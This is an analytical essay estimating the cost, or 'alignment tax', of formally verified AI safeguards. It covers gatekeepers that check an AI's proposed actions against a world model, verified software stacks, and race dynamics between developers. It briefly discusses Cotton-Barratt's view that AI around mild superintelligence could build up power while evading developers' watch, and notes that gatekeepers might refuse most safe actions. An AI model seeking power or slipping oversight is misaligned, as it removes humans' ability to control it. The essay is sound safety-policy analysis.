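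Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. In the second programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, she attributes the change to AI advancing faster than expected and a timely international consensus on using gatekeepers becoming less likely. ARIA moved the £18 million into open-source tools for writing and checking proofs, and made cybersecurity the first application. Physical systems remain a later goal, using a main controller with a monitor and a backup. The programme ends in 2027.

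By November 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. The projects' aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The results the page describes from the physical domains are preparatory. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply-chain workers, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. None of this gives a measured cost for running a gatekeeper.

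### One decision on a power grid

Dalrymple's possible applications include real-time power dispatch, which means deciding from moment to moment how much each power source should supply. It is a good example of where the costs would arise. All the figures here are invented.

Every five minutes, an AI sets the output of a gas plant for a town that also has a wind farm and a battery. The battery can supply or absorb up to 20 megawatts (MW) to cover any mismatch. According to the world model, the town will use between 96 and 106 MW over the next five minutes, and the wind farm will produce between 50 and 65 MW. The specification is that supply must match demand throughout.

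The AI proposes to run the gas plant at 40 MW. The largest possible shortfall is 106 − 50 − 40 = 16 MW, and the largest surplus is 65 + 40 − 96 = 9 MW. The battery can cover the shortfall if it holds at least 1.3 megawatt-hours, and it can absorb the surplus if it has some unused capacity. This arithmetic is the certificate, and the gatekeeper approves the plan.

On a real grid the certificate would be harder to find, because generators react to one another and power flows swing. One type Dalrymple lists is a barrier certificate, a function that is negative in every starting state and positive in every dangerous state, and that never rises to zero as the system runs. If such a function exists, the system can't reach a dangerous state. It plays the same role as an invariant in a software proof. Ammann hopes that AI can find certificates of this general kind by training neural networks to serve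 as the function.

Keeping the world model up to date also costs money. If residents install solar panels, a passing cloud can suddenly increase the town's demand on the grid, and the top of the range might rise to 111 MW. With the gas plant at 40 MW, the worst shortfall would then be 21 MW, which is more than the battery can cover. A gatekeeper using the old model would still approve the plan, because the proof would still be valid under that model.

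A new proof every five minutes would mean about 105,000 proofs a year, which would cost £10,500 at 10p each or over £1 million at £10 each. Each proof also has to be ready in time, and some decisions might come too quickly for a fresh one. Engineers would then have to prove the controller safe in advance, which is much harder if the controller is a large neural network.

The largest cost may come from rejecting safe actions because nobody can prove them safe. Suppose the AI proposes cutting the gas plant to 34 MW and using more of the wind power stored in the battery overnight. The worst-case shortfall would then be 22 MW, so the gatekeeper rejects the plan. The plan may still be safe, because the wind may never drop that low when demand is at its peak. If gas costs £80 per megawatt-hour more than stored wind power, burning the extra gas adds £40 each time, or £4.2 million a year if it happens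 in every period.

A more detailed model would reduce this loss. If wind never falls below 52 MW when demand is above 104 MW, the worst shortfall is exactly 20 MW and the gatekeeper can approve the plan. But this assumption about wind is based on past weather, and one unusual evening could prove it wrong. A more precise model therefore makes the AI more useful than a cautious one does, but the proof depends on more assumptions.

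If no proof arrives in time, or if sensors show that the model is wrong, a simpler backup controller takes over. A backup that always ran the gas plant at 45 MW would face a shortfall of at most 11 MW and a surplus of at most 14 MW, which leaves a margin for unexpected events. But it would cost £73 more per period than the AI's preferred plan, and engineers would have to verify and maintain it too.

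Whether these costs are too high depends on what the operator would otherwise do. Suppose the operator runs the plant at 45 MW because nobody trusts an AI with the grid. A verified AI that can always prove 40 MW safe would then save £3.5 million a year, before subtracting the cost of the proofs and the model. An unverified AI running the plant at 34 MW would save £7.7 million, but only if the operator were willing to use it. Where operators don't trust unverified AI, verified AI competes mainly with existing practice.

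### The case against accurate world models

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This showed that bugs would not make the software fail, but it didn't cover a faulty transistor or the landing itself. Dickson cites figures suggesting that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

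Biology is much harder to model than a grid. Dickson argues that a computer would have to simulate a human body for years to predict precisely how a new virus would affect people. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting data would be another obstacle. Google researchers spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the result filled 1.4 petabytes. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, supports building verified tools but calls it "uncompetitive" to build them instead of generally capable AI.

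Harm can also be hard to define, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. A genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, so a ban on false statements would not stop a chatbot from spreading misinformation. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and a simpler measure that usually tracks harm may stop doing so once an AI optimises for it.

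Even software raises this difficulty. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Dickson's essay imagines a program whose innocent-looking requests trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. To prove that this never happens, the gatekeeper would need a model of every system the program might contact. A defender of Dalrymple's earlier "open agency" plan answered a similar objection by saying that the gatekeeper need only show that a particular action is very unlikely to exploit such a bug, not that no bug exists. That is easier, but a cautious gatekeeper might still refuse most useful actions on the internet.

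Dickson also asks how customers could know that a proof applies to the machine or online chatbot they are using. Ammann lists this among the programme's open challenges.

### Probabilistic bounds, narrow domains and help from AI

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most e at each step, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with a probability of at least

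(1 − e)ⁿ

With one chance in a million at each five-minute step, the guarantee for the grid is 99.97% over a day but only 90% over a year. This is a reason to authorise an AI for a day at a time and check the model against new data before each renewal. The weak point is e, because people have to estimate it from experience, which is a poor guide to conditions that have never occurred.

Engineers also don't have to predict exactly what people will do. They can model a range of behavior and require safety in every case, as the grid example does with demand. This works when the range is narrow. But a chatbot's user could do almost anything with an answer, so a gatekeeper that required safety in every case would approve very few answers.

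Dalrymple and colleagues argue more boldly that accurate world models must be possible if AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity. The inference is weak because the AI's knowledge may be stored in weights that nobody can audit. A gatekeeper also has to judge every plan it receives, whereas an attacker needs to predict the results of only one successful plan.

They are more convincing when they argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and outside experts can challenge them. They give the example of bridges, about 25% of which collapsed within the decade in the 1870s, before better theory cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Dickson would fairly call such engineering calculations estimates, not guarantees, but an AI that failed as rarely as a modern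 bridge would still be valuable.

Dalrymple and colleagues make two proposals about DNA. One is for synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, which a list of forbidden sequences could specify. The other is for an AI that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. Someone replying to Dickson on the Alignment Forum objected that Dickson was criticising an impossible task when the real proposal is narrower. That is true of the first proposal, but Dickson's objection applies to the second, because a list can't identify a pathogen that nobody has seen before.

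Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits are theoretical as well as practical, since even simple forms of an AI verifying its own meaning are NP-complete. In the LessWrong discussion, Omohundro responds to arguments of this type that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify instead of trying to verify every possible system, and that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter. Another commenter objects that engineers use different approximations for each application and add large safety margins for effects that their models miss. A grid operator can add a safety margin by keeping spare capacity, but it is much less clear what the margin would be for a new virus or a piece of medical advice.

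Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but doubted that it would transform modelling before it became superhuman. AI has since become very good at the proofs, as the work on Signal and the 123 libraries shows. Those projects provide little evidence about how well AI can model the physical world. Language models can draft world models from scientific papers and look for cases where two specifications conflict, but people still have to audit the results, and AI can't supply measurements that nobody has made.

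### Which tasks suit a gatekeeper

The two sides are often arguing about different tasks. This table gives a judgement for each.

| Task | Is there a good world model? | Can people define the harm? | Who is mostly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting a program from specified attacks | Yes, of the code and processor | Yes | Proponents |
| Blocking known pathogens at a DNA synthesiser | Little needed beyond a list | Yes, as a match with the list | Proponents |
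| Power dispatch | Yes, over short periods | Yes | Proponents, if they claim only a probability |
| Driving in traffic | Partly | Mostly | Proponents for specified scenarios, sceptics for the open road |
| Judging a new DNA sequence | No | Only loosely | Sceptics |
| Acting freely on the internet | No | Partly | Sceptics |
| Giving personal advice | No | No | Sceptics |

Driving is a mixed case because people can define a collision without defining what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a full set of rules for specified scenarios and a smaller set for a backup system to follow outside those scenarios. The car would still need to detect when it had left the specified scenarios.

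A general-purpose assistant does many of the tasks at the bottom of the table, so a developer who insisted on a proof for everything would have little to sell. A gatekeeper could still control a few of the assistant's actions. For example, it could require a proof that an agent booking a holiday will spend no more than £500 and send payment details only to approved companies, without requiring a proof that the hotel is good.

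## An estimate of the alignment tax from these cases

Most of what surrounds an AI model is ordinary software, such as a gatekeeper that limits an assistant's spending. Earlier verification projects therefore give some idea of how much work it would take to prove things about that software. Averaging their figures would be of little use, because the teams proved different things about programs of very different sizes and recorded their effort in different units.

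| Case | Size | Property proved | Effort | Lines of proof | Upkeep | Speed or accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | Functional correctness | 20.5 person-years with tools, 11.5 without | 19 per line of C | 9–17% of the first proof for a change to under 5% of the code | Message passing about 10% slower than in a comparable kernel |
| CompCert | About 5,900 lines in an older version | Compiled program behaves like its source | 6 person-years | 5–6 per line | Not published | Compiled programs about 10% slower than GCC 4's at a low setting |
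| HACL* and EverCrypt | 135,000 lines of C and assembly | Functional correctness, memory safety | About 3 person-years for EverCrypt | About 2 lines of source and proof per line | Nearly a year to catch up with a new version of F* | Matches OpenSSL on AES-GCM |
| 123 libraries | 239 compiled programs | No crashes | Weeks of AI work | 33 per instruction in one program | Not tested | No change |
| Signal | At most 140,000 instructions | Secrecy and authentication | At most 20 person-weeks, plus computing | 46 per instruction | Not reported | No change |
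| Safe wallet | At most 24 kilobytes | Code matches a readable specification | 18 hours of AI work | Not reported | 4–9% per source update, 60% for a new compilation method | No change |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | Seven layers | Tiny changes never alter the label | About 10 cents a question in the 2026 contest | Not applicable | New proof after retraining | Accuracy falls from 89% to 79% |

The seL4, CompCert and HACL* rows are the easiest to compare because people wrote all three proofs and the proofs are about what source code does. The ratios still depend on what counts as proof. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives eight lines of proof per line of code for CompCert, while the table gives five to six. The effort figures also leave out some of the work. Ahman and colleagues put EverCrypt at roughly three person-years, but EverCrypt was only one part of Project Everest.

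The 123 libraries and Signal can be compared by lines of proof per machine instruction. Neither figure should be compared with seL4's 19, which is lines of proof per line of C.

A program can be free of crashes without being functionally correct. A permission system that never crashes, for example, could still approve every request. For a file parser, though, the absence of memory errors may be most of what a buyer wants, since attackers often use such errors to take control of a machine.

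seL4 shows how much the choice of property matters when the code and the team stay the same. The specifications and the two refinement proofs took 138 person-months. Klein and colleagues report about 40.7 for confidentiality, roughly five times as much as for integrity. They estimate that confidentiality would have taken at least 20 person-years if they had proved it directly for the C code.

### What ordinary software and frontier AI cost

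The tax also depends on what the unverified alternative would cost. Heiser (2009) estimated that a kernel like seL4 would take 4 to 6 person-years by traditional engineering. At the seL4 team's 2014 labour cost, that is $64 to $96 a line, so a million lines of similar code would cost $64 million to $96 million.

That figure is probably far too high now because of AI. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that one tester completed a 680,000-line code migration in less than a day, which would have taken an engineering team weeks. AI therefore lowers the cost of ordinary code as well as the cost of proofs. If it cut both by the same factor, the tax as a percentage would stay the same.

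A frontier developer's whole budget is a much larger base. *Anthropic's S-1*, by Augment, reports that Anthropic projected $10.9 billion in revenue and $559 million in operating profit for the second quarter of 2026, which implies costs of about $10.3 billion. The estimates below use four such quarters, or $41 billion a year. Anthropic's actual costs for the year could be quite different, because its revenue was only $4.8 billion in the first quarter and the company was growing fast. For comparison, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, put OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion.

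The cost of AI-written proof depends on the tokens the AI reads as well as those it writes. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) lists Opus 5.5 at $20 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens reread from its cache. If an agent rereads 100,000 tokens and writes 1,000 at each step, each step costs two cents for reading and two for writing, or $40 per million output tokens. The $10 assumed for the 123 libraries and Signal is a quarter of that and does not include reading.

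Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took about 460 output tokens per line. According to SiliconANGLE, the model that wrote it was roughly as capable as Claude Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says Opus 5.5 performs at that level on most work, so it is reasonable to apply Opus 5.5's list price to that token count. A line of proof then costs 1.8 cents, or about 10 cents if agents discard as large a share of their lines as Claude did on the 123 libraries. Anthropic presumably pays less than the list price for its own computing.

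### The first proof of a million-line stack

Proved software is the kind of verified AI whose cost is easiest to estimate. This example assumes a stack of one million lines around a model, including the sandbox, the permission system and the code that serves answers. Verifying that much code would be demanding. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* considers verifying more than a million lines a high-risk bet, even for funders who want ambitious projects.

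At seL4's rate of about $400 a line, the first proof would cost $400 million. That is 1% of $41 billion but 72% of the operating profit Anthropic projected for the second quarter. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* calculates that the projected profit margin was roughly 5%, so the company had little room for extra costs.

The $400 figure is also too high for the proof alone, because it includes designing and writing the kernel. The seL4 team forecast that proving a second kernel would take 6 person-years, which comes to $96 a line, or $96 million for the stack.

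Both totals assume that cost grows in proportion to size. With the square growth that the seL4 data suggest, the cost of N lines in k equal, independent parts, at c dollars a line for a part the size of seL4, is

c × N² / (8,700 × k)

If c is $96, a stack costs $96 million with 115 independent parts, $1.1 billion with ten, and $11 billion with one. The last figure is more than a quarter of the developer's yearly budget.

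Theorem's forecast of $220,000 for OpenSSL, which has more than 200,000 lines, implies a far lower rate of at most $1.10 a line, or $1.1 million for a million lines. Verification at that rate would show only that the stack doesn't crash. The forecast also looks optimistic at current token prices. At $40 per million output tokens, the earlier estimate for OpenSSL rises to between $0.6 million and $3.4 million, so Theorem would need shorter proofs, fewer tokens per line or cheaper computing to meet its forecast.

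For functional correctness, a stronger property, Signal is the best guide to what an AI-written proof would cost. If each line of source becomes five instructions, roughly what the earlier guess for OpenSSL implies, the stack has five million instructions. At Signal's 46 lines of proof per instruction, the proof would be 230 million lines and cost $4 million, or $24 million including discarded work. Applying Signal's rate to functional correctness is a guess, since its theorems are about secrecy and authentication.

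CPython provides a check on that guess. Andrews and Zhang needed 613,318 lines of Lean for 16% of CPython, so at the same rate the whole project would take about 3.8 million lines and cost $70,000 to $390,000. CPython has hundreds of thousands of lines of C, so that is probably at most $2 per line of C, compared with $4 to $24 a line at Signal's rate. The CPython theorems are cheaper to prove because they are about Lean copies of the code, but $24 million may still be too high.

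### Upkeep

The reply capabilities change to seL4 affected under 5% of the code, and re-verifying it took 17% as much effort as the team had put into the proof by then. If a stack changes by 5% every month and each change takes the same share of effort, a year of upkeep takes 12 × 17%, or about twice the effort of the first proof. At $400 a line, that would be $816 million a year for a stack of one million lines.

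This rule is pessimistic because many changes break very little, whereas reply capabilities broke invariants across the whole kernel. If repairs cost only the same share of a first proof as the share of code changed, changing 5% of the code each month would cost 0.6 of a first proof a year. The rule also overestimates the cost of very large changes. For a migration of 680,000 lines, which would affect 68% of the stack, it gives a cost of 2.3 first proofs, but the developer could discard the old proof and pay for one new one.

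Upkeep can also take a lot of work when the code hardly changes. To prove confidentiality, Klein and colleagues had to remove some of the freedom in seL4's abstract specification, because a specification that allows any choice also allows one that leaks a secret. Revising the specification and repairing the correctness proofs took about 18.5 person-months, or 14% of the effort for the two refinement proofs, while changing the scheduler itself took only 1.8 person-months.

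The next table adds the cost of a year's upkeep, under the pessimistic rule, to the cost of the first proof. It also shows how many days of delay would cost as much as the proof work. Anthropic's projected second-quarter revenue works out to $120 million a day. Assuming a new version raises revenue by 5%, each day of delay loses $6 million in revenue, before subtracting the cost of serving the extra customers.

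| Code changed each month | First proof $1.1 million (no crashes, Theorem's rate) | First proof $24 million (AI, Signal's rate) | First proof $400 million (people, seL4's rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.5 million (6 hours) | $33 million (6 days) | $560 million (94 days) |
| 5% | $3.3 million (13 hours) | $71 million (12 days) | $1.2 billion (203 days) |
| 20% | $10 million (under 2 days) | $215 million (36 days) | $3.7 billion (more than a year) |

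When people write the proofs, the labour is likely to cost more than the delay unless releases are held up for months. When AI writes them, 12 days of delay over a year, or about one day a month, cost as much as all the proof work, assuming a 5% monthly change. Claude needed 11 days for Fermat's Last Theorem, so one proof of that difficulty on the critical path could use up almost all of those 12 days.

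Cheaper tokens don't shorten a delay, but running more agents in parallel might. Checking would add little to the delay, since 1,000 processor cores could recheck 230 million lines in under 40 minutes at the speed assumed earlier. It would probably take much longer for agents to prove facts that have to be proved one after another, and for people to decide whether a changed specification is right.

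A developer can also release the new version first and prove it afterwards, as the seL4 team did with MCS. That removes most of the cost of delay, but if the stack changes every day and each proof takes a week, the version in use will never have a proof.

### The total for proved software

The remaining inputs are specification and speed. Leip treats the proof checker and the processor model as one-time work, so most of a developer's specification work is writing statements about its own programs, which take care to get right. Heiser's slides list about 150 errors in seL4's specification and 150 in its design, together nearly twice the 160 in its C code.

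Even a small loss of speed could be expensive, because frontier developers spend so much on computing. Cape Fear Advisors report that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, its largest computing supplier. If most of that bought computing, a verified stack that wasted 1% of the capacity would cost about $170 million a year. The slowdowns of about 10% in seL4 and CompCert would not carry over directly, since most of a model's computing takes place on AI chips rather than in the surrounding software, but a slow scheduler could leave those chips idle.

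The table below estimates the first-year cost of functional correctness for the whole stack. The inputs in brackets are assumptions. Specification costs $4 a line if one reader, paid $200 an hour, checks 50 lines an hour. It costs $20 a line if the reader checks 10 lines an hour, and $40 if two readers each check every line at that slower rate. The specification row includes the cost of revising the specification as fast as the code changes.

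| First-year cost in $ million | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0.2 (50,000 lines at $4) | 6 (200,000 lines at $20) | 32 (500,000 lines at $40) |
| First proof | 4 (AI, nothing discarded) | 24 (AI, with discarded work) | 400 (people, at seL4's rate) |
| Upkeep | 2 (1% changed a month) | 48 (5% a month) | 816 (5% a month) |
| Lost computing capacity | 0 | 17 (0.1%) | 170 (1%) |
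| Delay | 0 | 60 (10 days) | 360 (60 days) |
| Total | 6 | 155 | 1,778 |
| Share of $41 billion | 0.015% | 0.4% | 4.3% |

The middle estimate of $155 million is a tax of 0.4% on the whole company. On the stack alone, it is a tax of about 160% to 240% if people would have written the stack for $64 million to $96 million, and far more if AI would have written it. A company with $41 billion to spend can afford the proof, but a start-up that sells only the stack would more than double its costs.

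For a stack that only has to avoid crashing, the proof work would cost $3.3 million in the first year at Theorem's rate and a 5% monthly change. Writing the specification would add little if the developers already had fuzz tests.

Changing one input at a time in the middle estimate gives these totals:

| Input | Better case | Total | Worse case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proof | $4 million, nothing discarded | $96 million | $210 million, because the stack has only four independent parts | $722 million |
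| Lost computing capacity | None | $138 million | 2% | $478 million |
| Delay | None | $95 million | 60 days | $455 million |
| Code changed each month | 1% | $115 million | 20% | $306 million |
| Specification | $0.2 million | $149 million | $32 million | $180 million |

The structure of the stack affects the estimate most. The middle estimate assumes about 36 independent parts, each the size of the Signal program. With only four, each part would be nine times as large, and the proof and its upkeep would be nine times as expensive in total, because the cost of each part grows with the square of its size. Lost computing capacity has the second-largest effect. The 2% loss in the table is the most that Microsoft's product teams would accept for Azure's parsers, and here it would cost more than four times as much as the proof work.

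The specification adds little to the total cost, though most of the remaining risk may lie there. The table includes the cost of reading the specification carefully, but it can't include the cost of a mistake that every reader misses.

### Proved outputs: code delivered with a proof

For a company that sells AI-written code with proofs attached, the natural unit for measuring the alignment tax is a delivery, such as 1,000 lines of new code. Without a proof, AI would write those lines for about $18 if code takes as many tokens per line as proofs do. Review by an engineer who reads 200 lines an hour at $200 an hour would cost another $1,000. The unverified version therefore costs about $1,020, almost all of it for the engineer's time.

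A proof adds tokens to generate and a specification to review, but it can replace some reading of the code. Kleppmann would "much rather" have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. People still need to read some of the code, for instance to judge whether it will be easy to change.

| Per 1,000 lines of code (assumptions in brackets) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | $37 (2 lines per line of code, nothing discarded) | $1,940 (19 per line, with discarded work) | $23,500 (230 per line, with discarded work) |
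| Specification review | $200 (50 lines, 50 an hour) | $400 (100 lines, 50 an hour) | $20,000 (500 lines, two readers, 10 an hour) |
| Code review saved | $500 | $250 | $0 |
| Extra cost | −$263 | $2,090 | $43,500 |
| Tax | −26% | 205% | About 4,300% |

The low estimate uses HACL*'s proof-to-code ratio, the middle one uses seL4's, and the high one uses Signal's 46 lines per instruction. The range is so wide mainly because these ratios differ by a factor of more than 100. A developer can lower the ratio by having AI write code that is easy to prove correct and by verifying the source code, though the proof then usually depends on the compiler being correct.

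Two projects suggest that small programs fall towards the low end. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou's proofs of nine smart contracts cost about $44 each in subscriptions. SampCert, the verified noise generator that Amazon uses, has more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof written by people. Writing a proof of that length with AI would cost between $220 and $1,200. AI would probably need more lines to prove the same things, but even several times that price would be low for part of a commercial product.

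Human review takes less work per delivery when one specification serves many deliveries. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptography library that language models wrote in assembly language for six processor families. For each algorithm, agents prove that every assembly version meets the same Lean specification, so people can review one specification for all six versions. The proofs also establish that the code is constant-time, meaning that its running time reveals nothing about secret data.

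Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* goes further and argues that for some kinds of task, people can define once how to generate the specifications and then verify any number of outputs. Translating code from one language to another is such a task, because the new program only has to behave the same way as the old one. Where each customer wants something different, somebody still has to review each customer's specification.

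The 680,000-line migration shows how proof could save money by replacing review. Reading the result at 200 lines an hour would take 3,400 hours and cost $680,000. At the middle estimate's proof-to-code ratio, proving that the new code matches the old would cost about $240,000 if the agents discarded nothing, or $1.3 million if they discarded as much as Claude did on the 123 libraries. A proof that replaced all the reading would therefore cost about a third as much as review in the first case and nearly twice as much in the second. The calculation assumes that the old code's language already has a precise mathematical definition. It also compares the proof with a thorough review, and a company that would otherwise have relied on its existing tests would save much less.

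Formal models can be useful before anyone finishes a proof. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, used a couple of short prompts to have Opus 5.5 formalise the company's toolkit for building agents. This led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Engineers can also reuse a formal model of the code for fuzzing and regression testing. The table leaves out such savings, which would lower the tax.

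The estimate also leaves out the cost of errors that survive the proof. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that the HACL* team found bugs in its specifications twice in nine years of use. Users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that accompany the library. Two specification errors in nine years is a good record, but researchers wrote those specifications over many years from published algorithms, so a company that delivers a new specification every day should expect more errors.

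### Why a frontier model has no figure

For proved networks, the only good measurements come from small image classifiers, where the main drawback is lower accuracy. On handwritten digits, certifiable networks were 0.2 percentage points less accurate than networks trained to resist attacks, at the smaller allowed change. On CIFAR-10, they were 9.5 points less accurate at the smaller change and 19.9 at the larger. These three figures can serve as low, middle and high estimates for a product that consists of such a classifier. They can't be scaled up to a frontier model because, as the VGG-16 results showed, the difficulty of verification doesn't vary regularly with network size.

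The computing cost doesn't scale either. Contest questions cost about 10 cents each. Suppose, very generously, that a verifier could check a frontier model's behavior around each input for the same amount, and that the model gives a billion answers a day. The checks would cost $100 million a day, or $36.5 billion a year. That would nearly double the developer's spending, and the checks would establish only robustness.

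A useful estimate would need the cost of specifying what a safe model does, the length of the shortest proof, and the capability a developer would give up to make the network easier to verify. Nobody has any of these numbers. Leike's method of putting a price on lost capability works only if a larger certifiable network can match the original network's performance, and published methods still fall well short of this even on CIFAR-10.

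The formula for the tax compares two systems that do the same job, and no verified system does the job of a frontier model. The tax isn't necessarily infinite, since researchers might find a narrower property that is worth proving. Until then, any percentage given for the tax on a verified frontier model would be made up, no matter how cheap tokens became.

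## Would a lower tax change what AI developers do?

In the middle estimate, proving the software around a model costs 0.4% of a frontier developer's yearly spending. Whether the developer pays for it depends largely on who loses money when unproved code fails and on how close its rivals are when it would have to pay.

### A tax that changes with capability

The 0.4% is an average over a year of today's spending. In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) lets the tax vary with the technology's power. Suppose a technology at capability level C needs safety level S to avert the danger, with both levels measured by the total investment needed to reach them. The tax at that level is then S / C, and plotting it against C gives a curve.

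For some problems the curve soon drops close to zero. Once engineers know how to build with fire-resistant materials, they can use them in much larger buildings at little extra cost. Computer security keeps requiring new work, because each advance in the underlying technology opens new ways to attack it. A proved sandbox falls somewhere in between, because the first proof accounts for most of the cost but each change to the code adds some upkeep.

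Cotton-Barratt thinks whether developers will pay the tax depends most on how high it peaks, then on how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts and where the tax finally settles. A tax that never rose above 0.1% would cause little trouble, but if safety work ever cost 1,000 times as much as capability work, developers would need "very serious coordination" to pay for it.

A follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt's *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), places the peak of the safety tax at mild to moderate superintelligence. AI systems about as clever as people would find it hard to build up power, partly because developers would be watching for it and would control the computers. By the time AI is vastly cleverer than people, researchers (many of them AIs) will probably have worked out how to make it safe. The dangerous period is between these two stages. Cotton-Barratt isn't "super confident" about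 this, but if it is right, today's cost of verifying a sandbox is a poor guide to the tax when it matters most.

The peak also depends on which research AI automates first. Cotton-Barratt expects capability research to have an advantage because its progress is easier to measure. Proof is a partial exception because a proof checker clearly passes or fails every attempt, which helps explain why AI became good at proofs so quickly. But there is no such test for deciding what a safe superintelligence should be allowed to do.

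### A race between two developers

All the figures in this example are invented. Two developers with equal budgets are working through ten levels of capability, and the danger is at level 4. Each needs 100 days of capability work to get from one level to the next. The careful developer starts 90 days ahead and does all the safety work each level requires before moving on, while the rival does none.

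If the tax is 10.9% at every level, the careful developer loses 44 days by the end of level 4 and still finishes that level 46 days before the rival. If the tax is instead 1% at nine of the levels and 100% at level 4, the average is still 10.9%, but the careful developer loses 103 days by the end of level 4, so the rival finishes the level first with an unsafe system.

Suppose also that proofs take 30 of the 100 days of safety work at level 4, and that AI cuts that time by 90%. The safety work then takes 73 days, which is just short enough to put the careful developer ahead again.

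| Case | Careful developer finishes level 4 safely | Rival finishes level 4 | Careful developer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of 10.9% at every level | Day 444 | Day 490 | 46 days ahead |
| Tax of 100% at level 4, 1% elsewhere | Day 503 | Day 490 | 13 days behind |
| The same, with proofs 90% cheaper | Day 476 | Day 490 | 14 days ahead |
| Cheaper proofs, and capability work twice as fast from day 303 | Day 426 | Day 397 | 29 days behind |
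| Cheaper proofs, and all work twice as fast from day 303 | Day 390 | Day 397 | 7 days ahead |

In the last two rows, AI speeds up the rival as well. When the careful developer begins level 4 on day 303, the rival is 87 days of work behind. If capability work becomes twice as fast for both, the rival can make up that work in 44 days. The careful developer still has 73 days of safety work to do, and the tax at level 4 doubles to 146% because the capability work now takes only 50 days. The careful developer stays ahead only if AI speeds up the rest of the safety work too.

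So faster proofs can decide a close race, but only when proofs take up enough of the safety work at the dangerous level. If proofs had taken 10 of the 100 days instead of 30, cutting that time by 90% would have saved nine days, and the careful developer would still have lost. The example also assumes a fixed budget. A developer with money to spare could pay a separate team to verify its sandbox before reaching level 4, and would lose much less time.

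A developer may also be able to limit the expensive safety measures to a few actions. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *can the safety tax be highly concentrated* points out that a 100-fold tax on 0.1% of a system's actions adds only about 10% to its total cost. The developer might reserve costly, heavily vetted agents for jobs like migrating a major company's database, and use ordinary agents for the rest. A gatekeeper that checks only an assistant's payments would also limit the expense to a few actions. But the saving depends on finding the dangerous actions. If 1% of actions need the safety measures instead of 0.1%, the total cost is about double what it would be without them.

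Making AI development cheaper for careful companies may help less than expected. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, which summarizes work co-authored by Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, uses a model in which competitors divide their spending between safety, which lowers the chance of disaster, and performance, which helps them win. A related post, *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, finds that under some conditions a government that can raise costs for only one competitor should pick the careful one, because that competitor will cut performance by more than it cuts safety. This result concerns the price of inputs in general, such as computing. Proofs are a better target for a subsidy because making them cheaper lowers the price of safety alone.

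Rules that bind both developers would do more. IFP, a US think tank, proposes a form of "pacing" for automated AI research. If an activity crossed a preset risk threshold, policymakers would give companies incentives to move computing and staff to new applications or safety work. In the race, a rule that made the rival do the same 73 days of safety work at level 4 would delay the rival's finish until day 563, 87 days after the careful developer's.

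### Who pays when unproved code fails

Most developers aren't racing to build superintelligence, and for them the question is whether a proof makes money. One reason it often hasn't, according to Kleppmann, is that bugs are a negative externality, meaning their cost falls mostly on users instead of the developer.

In the earlier invented example of a company selling an AI agent, a $2.0 million proof cut the chance of a serious breach from 5% to 1%, and a breach would have cost the company $30 million. Suppose the breach would also cost customers and other people $70 million. The proof is then worth 4% of $100 million, or $4 million, to everyone together, which is twice its price. But it is worth only $1.2 million to the company, so the company won't buy it.

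If courts made the company pay at least half of the $100 million loss, the proof would be worth buying. As proofs get cheaper, a government needs to impose less liability to get developers to use them. When AI cut the total cost to $1.01 million, the company needed to bear only about a quarter of the loss for the proof to be worth buying, and it already bore 30%.

Liability works less well for a catastrophe, because a company can't lose more than it has. A company worth $1 billion that causes $100 billion of harm can pay for at most 1% of it. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Owen Cotton-Barratt on why daring scientists should have to get liability insurance*, discuss required insurance as a possible remedy, using the example of a researcher who creates a dangerous new virus. The researcher has personal reasons to be careful, but they are small compared with the hundreds of millions of deaths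 the virus could cause. An insurer that had to cover the damage would charge more for riskier work.

If the company were liable for the whole loss, a fair premium for the AI agent would be $5 million without the proof and $1 million with it. The $4 million difference is twice the cost of the proof. But the insurer would need to know the probability of a loss with and without the proof, and verified AI products are too new to have much claims history. A large enough disaster could also bankrupt the insurer.

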